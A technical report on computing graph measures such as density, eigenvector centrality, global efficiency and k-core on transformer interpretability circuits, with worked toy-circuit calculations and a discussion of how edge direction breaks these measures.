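# Graph measures applied to neural network circuits: what eigenvector centrality, density, global efficiency and k-core can and cannot reveal

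## How part of a neural network becomes a graph

A circuit is a part of a neural network's computation that by itself reproduces most of one behaviour, such as making a verb agree with its subject. Researchers draw circuits as graphs, with nodes for the parts that do the computing and edges for what passes between them. Sociologists and biologists have long used summary numbers to describe graphs of friendships or brain regions, and some interpretability researchers (people who try to work out how trained networks produce their outputs) now compute the same numbers on circuits. For example, they take density as a sign of redundancy. Whether this interpretation is right depends first on what the nodes and edges stand for, which differs between the two common ways of making the graph.

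### The transformer and its residual stream

Most of this work concerns transformers, the kind of network behind current language models. A transformer takes a text cut into tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. It first turns each token into a list of numbers, called an embedding. The embeddings then go through a stack of layers, each containing attention heads and an MLP (multilayer perceptron) block. Attention heads move information between token positions. For each position, a head computes how much weight to give every earlier position (its attention pattern) and copies over a transformed version of the information there. The MLP block processes each position separately, using thousands of simple units called neurons. After the last layer, a final step gives each possible next token a score, called its logit. A higher logit means a more probable token.

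Each component adds its output to a running total, the residual stream, and takes its input from that total. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, describe the stream as a shared communication channel that runs through the model. Because the contributions add up, the output of a head in layer 2 is still part of the total when a block in layer 20 takes its input, so the head affects the block directly. If we draw an edge wherever one component's output can enter another's input, nearly every component has an edge to every later one.

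GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019 and that researchers still use to test methods, has 12 layers, each with 12 heads and one MLP block. With one node for each head and MLP block, plus one for the input and one for the output, its graph has 158 nodes. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) gives the number of edges as 32,491. This exactly matches the count if every head has three separate inputs: queries and keys, which together fix the attention pattern, and values, the content that the head moves. Counting each connected pair of nodes only once gives 11,611 edges, so any measure that counts edges depends on the convention used.

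Each edge has a direction, from the component that produces an output to the component that takes it as input. The edges never form a loop, because the model runs through its layers once per predicted token and every edge points from something earlier in that run to something later. Heads in the same layer run in parallel, so no edges connect them. A predicted token returns to the model as input, but that starts a new run, and a circuit graph covers only one run. Mathematicians call a graph with directed edges and no loops a directed acyclic graph.

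### Component circuits

In the first kind of circuit graph, the nodes are attention heads and MLP blocks, and researchers look for the small share of edges that a behaviour needs. To find these edges, they need pairs of clean and corrupted inputs. In one task from Hanna and colleagues, the clean input is "The keys on the cabinet", which the model should continue with a plural verb such as "are". The corrupted input is "The key on the cabinet", which calls for "is". A metric M, such as the total probability of plural verbs minus that of singular verbs, measures how well the model's output fits the clean input.

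The direct way to test an edge from component u to component v is activation patching. The model runs on the clean input, but the edge carries the value that u produced on the corrupted input. If M drops, the behaviour depends on something the edge normally carries. This takes a separate run for every edge, which is slow for 32,491 edges and slower for larger models.

Edge attribution patching replaces all those runs with an estimate. Write z_u for the output of u on the clean input, z′_u for its output on the corrupted one, and L = −M for the loss. The estimated change in loss from patching the edge is

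(z′_u − z_u) · ∇_v L

that is, the change that patching would make to v's input, multiplied by the sensitivity of the loss to v's input. Two forward runs and one backward run give the scores of all edges at once. The weak point is that a gradient is a local slope. If the loss happens to be flat around the clean input, the edge gets a score near zero, even where the full swap would have changed the output a good deal.

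EAP-IG (edge attribution patching with integrated gradients), the method that Hanna and colleagues introduced, averages the slope over several blends of the two inputs:

score(u→v) = (z′_u − z_u) · (1/m) Σ ∂L(z′ + (k/m)(z − z′)) / ∂z_v, for k = 1 to m

Here z and z′ without a subscript are the token embeddings of the clean and corrupted inputs, and z_v in the derivative is the input of v. Five blends (m = 5) were enough in practice. The score is the edge's weight. A positive score means that corrupting the edge would raise the loss, so the edge supports the behaviour, and a negative score means the edge works against it. Researchers normally rank edges by the absolute value of the score. Hanna and colleagues note that keeping only the highest signed scores would give a circuit that performs better but omits components that matter because they suppress the behaviour.

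The next step is to decide where to cut the ranking, and here faithfulness comes in. To test a candidate circuit, one runs the model on clean inputs while every edge outside the circuit delivers its corrupted value. If b is the full model's score on clean inputs, b′ its score on corrupted inputs and c the score of the circuit, then

faithfulness = (c − b′) / (b − b′)

A faithfulness of 1 means the circuit alone does as well as the whole model, and 0 means it does no better than the model on corrupted text. Suppose the full model scores 4 on clean inputs and −4 on corrupted ones, and a circuit scores 2.8. Its faithfulness is (2.8 + 4)/(4 + 4), or 0.85. The plain ratio of 2.8 to 4 would give 0.70, so percentages from different papers are comparable only if the papers used the same formula. Hanna and colleagues aimed for circuits with a faithfulness of at least 0.85 and 1 to 2% of the edges,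 which is roughly 325 to 650 edges in GPT-2 small.

The procedure also changes the shape of the graph by deleting nodes left with no incoming edges, which get only corrupted input, and nodes left with no outgoing edges, which have no effect on the output. It repeats this until no such nodes remain. With the older method, which does not use integrated gradients, this deleted the entire 100-edge and 200-edge circuits on the verb task.

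In *How Do Large Language Models Learn Concepts During Continual Pre-Training?* (2026), Yao, Li and colleagues use all four measures that this report examines. They trained models on facts about invented concepts and extracted a circuit for each concept. They wanted circuits for hundreds of concepts at many points in training, which ruled out exact patching. Their metric is the logit of the correct answer minus the logit of a wrong answer taken from another concept. They ranked edges by absolute EAP-IG score and kept the smallest top-ranked set that preserved at least 70% of the model's performance on that metric. They call 70% a heuristic and say that thresholds of 90% or higher often give circuits too large to interpret. It is unclear from their description which text produced the corrupted activations, because the corrupted version of each fact swaps the answer, but the clean input is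 the text before the answer.

On all six tasks that Hanna and colleagues tried, EAP-IG scores correlated above 0.8 with scores from real patching. The resulting circuits were not always as faithful as those from real patching. On a task where the model must name who receives an object (Mary and John appear in the text, which stops as John hands something over, so the next word should be "Mary"), EAP-IG circuits levelled off at a faithfulness of about 0.6 when the metric was the logit difference, while circuits from real patching quickly passed 0.8. On some other tasks, EAP-IG did as well as real patching or better. It seems fair to treat the edges of a component circuit as good estimates, but many different sets of edges can reach the same faithfulness.

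### Attribution graphs

A whole MLP block takes part in many unrelated behaviours. A single neuron is a finer unit, but it often responds to several unrelated things, probably because models represent more concepts than they have neurons. The second kind of graph instead uses features, which are directions in the model's activity that each ideally respond to one recognisable thing, such as the word "digital" or the end of a plural subject.

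*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) gets its features from a transcoder, a second network trained to predict the output of an MLP block from its input. The transcoder has a very large number of units, called features, and its training penalises it for using more than a few at a time. In the paper's cross-layer version, a feature takes its input at one layer and contributes to the predicted MLP output at that layer and all later ones, which shortens paths through the graph. On one analogy prompt, the average path from input to output had 2.3 steps, against 3.7 with a separate transcoder for each layer. The paper's largest transcoder for an 18-layer research model had 10 million features, with an average of 88 active on each token.

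Replacing the MLP blocks with the transcoder gives a replacement model that only roughly copies the original. For the 18-layer model, it picked the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts, which excluded prompts where the original was wrong or very confident. To study a particular prompt, Ameisen and colleagues therefore make two corrections. At each layer and token position, they add an error term, the difference between the true MLP output and the transcoder's prediction. They also freeze the attention patterns and the scaling factors the model uses to normalise its activity at their values from the original run. The corrected model then gives exactly the original's output on that prompt. The corrections guarantee this match, so it is not evidence that the two models reach the output in the same way.

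Freezing is what makes clean edge weights possible. With the attention patterns fixed, the direct effect of one feature on another is linear, and the weight of an edge from s to t is

A(s→t) = a_s × w(s→t)

where a_s is the activity of the source feature on this prompt and w(s→t) is the strength of the connection. The weights of all edges into a feature add up to its total input. The nodes are of four kinds: active features, token embeddings, error terms and output logits. A feature that is active at two positions appears as two nodes. Edges run only from earlier layers to later ones, and only from the same or an earlier position, so this graph too is directed and acyclic. Error nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, since nothing in the graph explains them.

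A positive edge raises the value of its target and a negative edge lowers it. On the prompt "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", basketball features have positive edges to the logit for "basketball" and negative edges to the logit for "football". These negative edges help the model get the right answer, whereas a negative score in a component circuit marks an edge that hurts the behaviour. An analysis of signs therefore can't be carried over unchanged from one kind of graph to the other.

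Because attention is frozen, the graph does not show why the model attended to one word over another. Given a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later breaks off after "Aunt", a model predicts "Sally". The attribution graph for this prompt has edges from the earlier "Sally" to the prediction and little else. It omits the interesting step, in which an attention head finds the word that followed "Aunt" the first time, because that step happens inside the attention pattern. Ameisen and colleagues write that they found many cases where this omission makes the graphs essentially useless. The graphs also leave out inactive features by default, even when the suppression of a feature explains the output.

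Even for a short prompt the raw graph can have millions of edges, so the next step is pruning. The algorithm takes the absolute value of every edge weight and rescales the edges into each node so that they sum to 1. Call the resulting matrix A. The influence of every node on every other, along paths of any length, is then

B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

and the sum has finitely many non-zero terms because no path can return to its start. The algorithm ranks nodes by their influence on the output logits, keeps the top nodes that together account for 80% of it, and then drops the weakest edges among those that remain. This typically cuts the number of nodes by a factor of about 10 and the number of edges by about 500. The 80% is an arbitrary choice, as Ameisen and colleagues say themselves, and it matters for anything one computes afterwards. For one acronym prompt, a threshold of 95%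 left 236 nodes, the default left 55, and 70% left 27.

Two scores measure how much of the computation a graph captures. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that traces back to the prompt's tokens through features alone; the rest starts at error nodes. The completeness score is more lenient. It is the average share of each node's incoming influence that comes from something other than an error node, with more weight on influential nodes. For one example prompt, Ameisen and colleagues report that the graph from their 10-million-feature transcoder scored 0.61 for replacement and 0.80 for completeness. In *Cross-Layer TopK*, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared four ways of training cross-layer transcoders for Qwen3-8B-Base, an open model with 8 billion parameters. Averaged over 100 prompts, replacement scores ranged from 0.577 to 0.617 and completeness scores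 from 0.889 to 0.902.

Errors that compound from step to step would produce this kind of gap between the two scores. If every node got nine-tenths of its input from known sources, a chain of five steps would retain 0.9⁵, or 59%. With the best of the four Qwen transcoders, about 38% of the influence on the predicted token starts at error nodes before any pruning. Individual cases can be much worse than the average. On an obfuscated request for malware, almost all the nodes on the garbled words were error nodes, and the model's refusal could not be traced to its source.

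A high score would still not show that the original model uses the mechanism in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues tested whether it does by switching off features one at a time on 20 prompts and measuring the effect on later features in the original model. The influence between pairs of features in the graph matched the measured effects fairly well, with a rank correlation of 0.72. But the corrected replacement model matched the original much less closely several layers after a change. Single edges and short chains therefore deserve more trust than long paths, and some graph measures depend on paths across the whole graph.

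Tools for building attribution graphs are now easy to get. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) released *circuit-tracer*, an open library that builds these graphs from a single prompt for models of up to 14 billion parameters. In a 2025 review, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues counted over 7,000 graphs made on one public website. They also wrote that in many cases error nodes are too common for anyone to trace the important circuits.

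### Why people want one number for a whole graph

A component circuit in GPT-2 small has hundreds of edges, a pruned attribution graph often has tens of thousands, and each new prompt produces a different graph. Lindsey and colleagues call attribution graphs "execution traces". Such a graph can show how a model adds 57 and 39, but does not directly show how it adds numbers in general. Matching graphs node by node is also difficult. Ameisen and colleagues took twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all twelve. How much circuits vary depends heavily on the choice of node. Li and Subramani extracted a separate circuit for each example of a task, made of the top 10% of nodes by EAP-IG score. Nodes that recurred in at least half the examples made up a median of 88.6% of a circuit when the nodes were heads and MLP blocks, and 3.9% when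 they were neurons. A summary number such as density, eigenvector centrality, global efficiency or k-core avoids the matching problem, because a researcher can compute it for each graph separately and compare the values across hundreds of concepts or stages of training, as Yao and colleagues did. It also discards the identity of the nodes, so two circuits with no component in common can have the same value.

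## What the four measures compute and what they are taken to mean

The four measures and their usual interpretations come from the study of chess tournaments, friendships, subways and the Internet. Yao and colleagues explain briefly that they chose them because they are standard measures of redundancy, node importance, efficient information flow and robustness in the literature on graphs. Computing all four by hand on a small graph makes it easier to judge whether those interpretations also hold for a circuit.

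Take a toy circuit with six nodes. The input I feeds three attention heads in the same layer, A, B and C. All three heads feed an MLP block M, and M feeds the output O. The seven edges are

I→A, I→B, I→C, A→M, B→M, C→M, M→O

The calculations below ignore edge direction. This step, called symmetrising, is common because the usual form of eigenvector centrality does not work on a directed graph without cycles.

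### Density

Density is the number of edges present divided by the number possible. A graph with N nodes has N(N − 1)/2 pairs of nodes, so with E edges

density = 2E / (N(N − 1))

The toy circuit has 15 pairs and 7 edges, which gives 7/15, or 0.467.

Yao and colleagues interpret higher density as more redundant connections, which makes some sense. Joining six nodes into one connected graph takes at least five edges, for a density of 0.333. The toy circuit has seven, so we could delete I–A and B–M and still have a path between every pair of nodes. The two extra edges create alternative routes from I to M, which can pass through A, B or C.

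Whether these routes are redundant depends on what they carry, which density doesn't measure. If A, B and C all copy the same fact to M, the model can lose any two of them and still perform the task. The density is still 0.467 if each sends M a different fact and all three are required, but then the model can't lose any of them.

Density also depends heavily on the number of nodes, so two circuits with the same number of edges can have very different densities. A circuit with 400 edges has a density of 0.226 if it has 60 components and 0.081 if it has 100.

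### Eigenvector centrality

Eigenvector centrality gives each node a score proportional to the sum of its neighbours' scores. A node scores highly if it has many neighbours or if its neighbours score highly.

The idea behind eigenvector centrality began with chess tournaments. Organisers in the 19th century ranked players by their total points, so a win over a weak player counted as much as a win over a strong one. According to Vigna's *Spectral Ranking* (2009), the Austrian player Oscar Gelbfuhs proposed a second round of scoring in 1873, in which each player would receive the scores of everyone they had beaten, plus half the scores of everyone they had drawn with. This step can be repeated, and in 1895 the mathematician Edmund Landau pointed out that the ranking depends on the number of repetitions. He proposed looking instead for scores that another round would only multiply by a common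 factor.

In symbols, let a_ij be 1 if an edge joins nodes i and j, and 0 otherwise. The scores x must satisfy

λ x_i = Σ_j a_ij x_j

for every node i, with the same factor λ throughout. This makes x an eigenvector of the matrix of edges, and λ its eigenvalue. A matrix has several eigenvectors, and Landau's first paper did not settle which one to use. Sinn and Ziegler (2022), in *Landau on Chess Tournaments and Google's PageRank*, describe how he did so in 1914 with the then new Perron–Frobenius theorem. For a connected undirected graph, the theorem guarantees that the largest eigenvalue has an eigenvector with only positive entries, unique up to scaling. Those entries are the centralities.

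Landau argued against using his own method in competitions. In one of his examples, player 1 beats players 2 and 3, and player 2 beats player 3. The scores are 1, 0 and 0, so player 2 gains nothing by beating player 3. If we draw an arrow from the winner of each game to the loser, this tournament is a directed graph without loops, like a circuit.

The sociologist John Seeley, who did not know of Landau's work, applied the same idea in 1949 to who liked whom in a group of children, according to *Axioms for Centrality* (2013). Claude Berge's 1958 textbook on graph theory extended it to directed graphs in general, using the example of a graph of which people influence which others. PageRank, Google's original method for ranking web pages, is a later variant.

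The usual algorithm is power iteration. Every node starts with a score of 1. In each round, the sum of its neighbours' scores replaces its own score, and one rescales the results and repeats until they settle. On the toy circuit they never do. Every edge joins one of I and M to one of A, B, C and O, so the two groups keep trading high scores. M's score is 2 times A's after the first round, equal to it after the second, 1.92 times it after the third and equal again after the fourth. The remedy is to include the node's own score in the sum. This raises every eigenvalue by 1 and leaves the eigenvectors as they were. Without rescaling, the first five rounds then look like this:

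| Round | I | A, B and C (each) | M | O |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 2 |
| 2 | 13 | 12 | 16 | 7 |
| 3 | 49 | 41 | 59 | 23 |
| 4 | 172 | 149 | 205 | 82 |
| 5 | 619 | 526 | 734 | 287 |

Only the ratios between the scores matter, so researchers usually scale them to unit length, so that their squares add up to 1. After five rounds, the scaled scores are 0.542 for M, 0.457 for I, 0.388 for each head and 0.212 for O. With further rounds, they settle at 0.540, 0.457, 0.390 and 0.211.

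A graph this small also has an exact solution. By symmetry, A, B and C have the same score, so four equations remain:

λx_I = 3x_A

λx_A = x_I + x_M

λx_M = 3x_A + x_O

λx_O = x_M

Eliminating the scores gives λ⁴ − 7λ² + 3 = 0, whose largest solution is λ = 2.558. If we set x_A to 1, then x_I = 3/2.558 = 1.173, x_M = 2.558 − 1.173 = 1.385 and x_O = 1.385/2.558 = 0.541. Scaling these to unit length gives the values above.

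People usually call a node with a high score a hub. M fits the description well, since everything on its way to the output passes through it. But the output has the lowest score, even though every path in the circuit ends there. It has only one neighbour, and once we ignore direction, being the end point of the computation doesn't raise its score.

Yao and colleagues summarise a circuit's scores by their standard deviation, and they interpret a higher value as a more concentrated hub structure. The standard deviation is zero if all nodes have the same score, as in a ring, and it grows when a few nodes score far above the rest. Freeman (1979), in *Centrality in Social Networks*, had already summarised networks by how unevenly centrality is spread, pairing each measure for nodes with a measure of how centralised the entire network is. *How Do LLMs Acquire New Knowledge?* (2025), an earlier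 study of circuits during training, also describes circuits as concentrated, with the hypothesis that a small set of critical edges and nodes comes to dominate the flow of information.

In the toy circuit the mean score is 0.396. M is 0.143 above it, I is 0.061 above, each head is 0.006 below and O is 0.185 below. The squares of these differences add up to 0.0587. Dividing by 6 and taking the square root gives a standard deviation of 0.099. The standard deviation is supposed to reveal a hub, but the low score of the output, O, contributes 58% of the sum of squares, against 35% for the high score of M.

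The standard deviation also depends on the number of nodes, N. When the scores have unit length, their variance is 1/N minus the square of their mean, so the standard deviation is always below 1/√N. In a star graph, one central node connects to all the others, which have no further edges. With 100 outer nodes, the centre scores 0.707 and each outer node 0.071. The centre is clearly a hub, yet the standard deviation is 0.063, lower than the 0.099 of the toy circuit. Comparing standard deviations between circuits with different numbers of nodes is therefore risky without a correction for size.

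### Global efficiency

Latora and Marchiori, in *Efficient Behavior of Small-World Networks*, introduced global efficiency in 2001 to measure how well a network exchanges information. Earlier work had used the average distance between nodes, where distance means the number of edges on the shortest path. This becomes infinite as soon as one node is cut off from the rest. Latora and Marchiori averaged the reciprocals of the distances instead, so that a pair with no path between them contributes zero:

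E = (1 / (N(N − 1))) Σ 1/d_ij, over all i ≠ j

Here d_ij is the distance between i and j. The sum counts each pair twice, once in each order, so for an undirected graph one can average over the pairs.

Most of the computation is finding the shortest path between every pair of nodes. Floyd–Warshall, one of the two algorithms that Latora and Marchiori used, starts from a table of distances with a 1 for every pair that shares an edge and infinity for every other pair. It then goes through the nodes one at a time and replaces a pair's distance if a route through that node is shorter. In the toy circuit, allowing routes through A reduces the distance from I to M from infinity to 2. Allowing routes through M then gives a distance of 3 from I to O.

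At the end, the 15 pairs divide as follows:

- Seven pairs are at distance 1, one for each edge.
- Seven pairs are at distance 2: I–M, A–B, A–C, B–C, A–O, B–O and C–O.
- One pair, I–O, is at distance 3.

The sum of the reciprocals is 7 + 7/2 + 1/3 = 10.83, and the global efficiency is 10.83/15, or 0.722.

Yao and colleagues take higher global efficiency to mean that signals can propagate more efficiently across the graph. Latora and Marchiori based this interpretation on the assumptions that every node sends information through its edges at the same time and that the efficiency of communication between two nodes is inversely proportional to the distance between them. The second assumption is part of the measure's definition, so a high value can't be evidence for it. That assumption is reasonable for the Internet, where each additional step takes time.

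In a circuit, the formula also counts pairs of nodes that exchange no signal. A and B are heads in the same layer, so no signal passes between them, but they still add 1/2 to the sum because they are two steps apart, through either I or M. The three pairs of heads contribute 1.5 of the 10.83, or about 14%.

Global efficiency also depends heavily on density. Each pair of nodes with an edge contributes 1, and each pair without one contributes at most 1/2, so if D is the density, the efficiency lies between D and (1 + D)/2. For the toy circuit these limits are 0.467 and 0.733, and the actual value, 0.722, is near the upper one. In circuits where almost every pair of nodes is within two steps, efficiency is close to (1 + D)/2, so correlations of both measures with the same behaviour are hardly two separate findings.

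Edge lengths also make a large difference to efficiency. Latora and Marchiori computed the efficiency of the 124-station Boston subway in two ways. It was 0.10 when every tunnel counted as one step, and 0.63 when they used the geographical distances between stations and compared the network with an ideal one that had a direct tunnel between every two stations. The edges of a circuit have scores rather than lengths, and Yao and colleagues' definition does not mention weights. Including the scores would require converting strong effects into short distances and choosing a rule for negative scores, which have no obvious length.

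### k-core and core number

The k-core of a graph is its largest subgraph in which every node has at least k neighbours within that subgraph. Stephen Seidman proposed it in 1983. Batagelj and Zaveršnik's *An O(m) Algorithm for Cores Decomposition of Networks* lists it among many attempts to define a cohesive group, meaning people with relatively strong or frequent ties to one another. Most of the alternatives are slow to compute on large networks, but the paper's algorithm finds cores in time proportional to the number of edges.

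The k-core of a graph is what remains after removing every node with fewer than k neighbours and repeating until there are no such nodes left. This process, often called peeling, can take several rounds because removing some nodes can leave others with fewer than k neighbours. A node's core number is the highest k for which it is in the k-core.

In the toy circuit, O has one neighbour, each head has two, I has three and M has four. For k = 2, we remove O, which leaves M with three neighbours. All five remaining nodes have at least two, so they form the 2-core. For k = 3, we remove A, B and C. I and M then have no neighbours, so we remove them too, and there is no 3-core. The core number is 2 for every node except O, which has 1. The mean core number is 11/6, or about 1.83.

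| Node | Neighbours | Eigenvector centrality | Core number |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 3 | 0.457 | 2 |
| A, B and C (each) | 2 | 0.390 | 2 |
| M | 4 | 0.540 | 2 |
| O | 1 | 0.211 | 1 |

Yao and colleagues summarise a circuit by its mean core number, which they describe as capturing the depth of the densely connected core and use as a proxy for resilience to disruption. The mean depends partly on how many nodes belong to a tightly connected group, whereas a single small group of this kind can determine the highest core number in the graph.

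A core number guarantees a modest kind of robustness. A node in the k-core can lose any k − 1 of its neighbours there and still have at least one left, but this doesn't prevent the graph as a whole from splitting. Batagelj and Zaveršnik note in *Generalized Cores* that a core need not be connected. Even when it is, two dense groups joined by a single edge can have high core numbers throughout, and cutting that edge separates them.

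A circuit's robustness depends on whether signals can still get from the input to the output after a node is removed. In the toy circuit, A and M have the same core number, but removing M cuts off the output, while removing A leaves the input connected to M through B and C. Latora and Marchiori measured fault tolerance by local efficiency, which is the efficiency among a node's neighbours once that node is removed, averaged over all nodes. Local efficiency is zero in the toy circuit because no two neighbours of any node share an edge, even though k-core, which is also used to measure robustness, places five of the six nodes inside a core.

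Like efficiency, the mean core number depends partly on density. A node's core number can't exceed its number of neighbours, so the mean core number can't exceed the average number of neighbours. That average equals the density times N − 1, which is 2.33 in the toy circuit. Polanco and Newman (2023), in *Hierarchical core-periphery structure in networks*, remark that the k-core method essentially equates the core with the nodes that have many neighbours.

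A hub can have a low core number, so a core is not the same as a set of hubs. The centre of the 100-point star has a core number of 1, as does every other node in it, and this is the lowest value possible in a connected graph. *A Clarified Typology of Core-Periphery Structure in Networks* (Gallagher, Young and Foucault Welles, 2020) distinguishes two arrangements that people often lump together: a hub with spokes, which an older method by Borgatti and Everett is designed to find, and a series of nested layers, which peeling finds. Across the paper's large collection of social, biological and technological networks, the two methods' divisions differed by a median of 35% of the maximum possible. A researcher who reports a "core" should therefore say which of these arrangements the circuit has.

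### What kind of flow a measure assumes

"Hub" and "efficient" both describe traffic, but a graph doesn't specify how traffic moves. Borgatti (2005) argues in *Centrality and network flow* that anyone who interprets a centrality measure has assumed a particular kind of flow, usually without noticing. He classifies flows by the route they take and by how they spread. Traffic may follow only shortest paths, any path that visits no node twice, any trail that uses no edge twice, or any walk, which can repeat both nodes and edges. It may spread by transfer, like a parcel that is only ever in one place at a time. It may also spread by serial replication, like gossip that one person tells another and both then know, or by broadcast, like a radio signal that reaches all its receivers together.

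Borgatti simulated different kinds of flow and measured how soon and how often traffic reached each node. He found that the standard formulas fully apply only to the flows they were designed for, and give what he calls the "wrong" answer for other flows. He adds that the most popular measures do not suit most of the flows researchers care about.

Global efficiency uses only shortest paths, but *A measure of betweenness centrality* points out that in most networks information also travels along other routes. Eigenvector centrality is based on unrestricted walks. After k rounds of plain power iteration, a node's score is the number of walks of length k that start there. If the relative scores converge as k grows, their limit is the eigenvector centrality. In the symmetrised toy circuit, these walks include I–A–I–A–I, which goes back and forth over one edge. *Adjustable reach in a network centrality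 based on current flows* (2020), which extends Borgatti's scheme, describes two close relatives of eigenvector centrality, PageRank and Katz centrality, in the same terms. In both, influence copies itself and can travel in cycles, even over the same edge repeatedly. Density and core numbers depend only on counts of neighbours, not on routes, so they carry no information about how a signal moves.

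In a transformer, the residual stream makes every component's output available to all later components without using it up. The graph has no loops, so signals only move forward. They take all the available paths at once, and their effects add up where the paths meet. In Borgatti's terms, this is a broadcast along all directed paths. Global efficiency uses only the shortest of these paths, and eigenvector centrality on a symmetrised graph adds backward steps that the model can't take.

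Treating longer paths as less efficient also fits neural networks badly. Because the model always runs through all its layers, a signal that goes straight from the embedding to the output arrives no sooner than one that passes through ten MLP blocks. The longer path adds computation, which some behaviours presumably need. A circuit with low global efficiency could therefore pass signals poorly, or it could perform a harder task. Short paths may preserve information better, but that would need a separate test.

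An older measure, proposed by Leo Katz in 1953, comes closer to the right kind of flow. It adds up the paths of every length that lead into a node, discounting longer ones to keep the sum finite. A graph without loops needs no discount, and the influence matrix that Ameisen and colleagues use to prune attribution graphs is the same calculation with weighted edges. If we keep the edge directions in the toy circuit and count the paths that end at each node, the output O moves from last place to first with 7 paths, while M has 6, each head has 1 and I has 0.

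Counting paths still assumes that a signal stays the same as it travels, as a parcel does. Transformer components change what they receive, so M's output is not a copy of A's output. Signals can also cancel. If heads A and B push M's input equally far in opposite directions, they have no combined effect on M, but all four measures still count their edges in full.

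## What follows mathematically when the graph is a circuit

The calculations on the toy circuit ignored the direction of its edges. Because the circuit has no directed loops, including the directions stops eigenvector centrality and k-core from giving useful values and limits density and global efficiency to half their usual maximum.

### Why directed eigenvector centrality fails

Number the nodes of a circuit in the order in which the model computes them, with heads in the same layer in any order. Every edge then goes from a lower number to a higher one. Let G be the adjacency matrix, with a 1 in row i and column j if an edge runs from i to j, and a 0 otherwise. The entries of G² count the two-step paths between nodes, those of G³ the three-step paths, and so on. Since no path can return to an earlier node, there is a longest path, and every power of G higher than its length is zero. A matrix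 with a power equal to zero is called nilpotent. In the toy circuit, the only non-zero entry of G³ is a 3, for the three three-step paths from I to O, and G⁴ is zero.

All eigenvalues of a nilpotent matrix are zero. If Gx = λx, then applying G k times gives Gᵏx = λᵏx. For large enough k the left side is zero, so λ must be zero.

In directed eigenvector centrality, λ times a node's score must equal the sum of the scores of the nodes that feed it. With λ = 0, that sum must be zero for every node. Scores can't be negative, so every node that feeds another node scores zero, and in the toy circuit only O can have a positive score. Landau's three-player tournament has the same problem.

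The R version of igraph, an open library for graph analysis, ignores edge directions by default when computing eigenvector centrality, so it returns ordinary-looking scores for an undirected version of the circuit. With directions switched on, it returns an eigenvalue of zero and a score of zero for every node.

NetworkX, a widely used Python library, keeps edge directions. Its standard function uses power iteration, including each node's own score in the sum, and raises an error if the scores have not settled after 100 rounds, as happens on the toy circuit. After k rounds, the unscaled score of M is 3k²/2 + 3k/2 + 1 and that of O is k³/2 + k/2 + 1, so the ratio of M's score to O's shrinks only about as fast as 3/k. With a higher limit, the function would stop after roughly 700 rounds, with a score of almost 1 for O and 0.004 for M. A second NetworkX function rejects every circuit with more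 than one node. It accepts only strongly connected graphs, in which every node has a path to every other, because on other graphs rounding errors could determine which of many eigenvectors it returned.

Yao and colleagues do not specify whether they ignored edge directions. If a solver returns 1 for the output and 0 for the other nodes, the standard deviation of the scores is √(N − 1)/N, which depends only on the number of nodes N. The standard deviation would then measure circuit size, even though it appears to measure hubs.

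A reply in the igraph user forum thread *What is the meaning of warning .c:348 in eigen_centrality?* says that people generally use hub and authority scores for directed graphs. A node's hub score is proportional to the sum of the authority scores of the nodes it points to, and its authority score is proportional to the sum of the hub scores of the nodes that point to it. These scores exist for circuits but don't help much in the toy circuit. If all scores start equal, M ends up with a hub score of zero and O with an authority score of zero. Other starting scores give other results, because two solutions share the largest eigenvalue.

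### Katz centrality and the influence matrix

Katz centrality, the discounted count of paths into a node, doesn't require a positive eigenvalue. The researcher picks a number α, a path of k steps counts for αᵏ, and the scores are the column sums of

αG + α²G² + α³G³ + …

On a graph with loops, α must be less than 1 divided by the largest eigenvalue, but on a circuit any α works.

The choice of α still affects the ranking. In the toy circuit, M scores 3α + 3α² and O scores α + 3α² + 3α³. The scores are equal when α is √(2/3), or about 0.82. O ranks first above that value, and M ranks first below it.

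The influence matrix for attribution graphs, (I − A)⁻¹ − I, is this series with α = 1 and rescaled edge weights, A, in place of the 1s in G. (Here I is the identity matrix, not the input node.) The influence matrix's entries are shares of influence, whereas Katz centrality on an unweighted graph counts paths.

If the three edges into M have equal weight, counting paths and measuring influence give different rankings. M and the heads each have one path to the output, so counting paths ranks them equally. In the influence matrix, M has an influence of 1 on the output and each head has 1/3. If M simply adds up its inputs, the influence ranking is better, because removing M stops the whole signal and removing one head stops a third of it.

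Ameisen and colleagues also measured how much the model's output probabilities changed when they switched off single features. A feature's influence on the output predicted the size of the change better than the weight of its direct edge to the output did, and both predicted it better than the feature's activity did. This is good evidence that the influence matrix measures importance. The evidence doesn't apply to eigenvector centrality on a symmetrised graph, which counts a different set of walks.

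### Density, efficiency and k-core with directions kept

Directed density divides the number of edges by the number of ordered pairs, N(N − 1). In a circuit, an edge between two nodes can run in only one direction, so directed density can't exceed 1/2. Transformers stay slightly below this limit because heads in the same layer have no edges between them. The 144 heads of GPT-2 small form 20,592 ordered pairs, of which 9,504 can have an edge, so the maximum density is 0.46. Ignoring direction halves the number of pairs and doubles the maximum density to 0.92. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports directed densities but ignores direction when measuring path lengths, so a reader has to double the densities before relating them to the path lengths.

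Directed global efficiency also has a maximum of 1/2, since at least one of the two directions between any pair of nodes has no path and contributes zero. In the toy circuit, 12 of the 30 ordered pairs have a path. The reciprocals of their distances sum to 9.33, which gives an efficiency of 0.311. The three pairs of heads, which exchange no signal, no longer contribute, so the directed version describes the circuit better.

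A k-core based on incoming edges is always empty for k of 1 or more, so every node in a circuit has core number 0. Each node in such a core would need at least k incoming edges from other nodes in the core, but in any set of nodes, the one that the model computes first has no incoming edges from the rest. The same is true for outgoing edges, because the node that the model computes last has no edges to the rest.

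By the same argument, the first node in a k-core of the symmetrised graph has at least k edges within the core, all outgoing, and the last node has at least k, all incoming. A 3-core therefore contains a node whose output goes to at least three others and a node that combines at least three inputs. The reverse doesn't hold. The toy circuit has both kinds of node, I and M, but no 3-core, because each head has only two neighbours.

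| Toy circuit | Directions kept | Directions dropped |
|---|---|---|
| Density | 0.233 | 0.467 |
| Eigenvector centrality | 1 for O, 0 for all others | 0.211 to 0.540 |
| Global efficiency | 0.311 | 0.722 |
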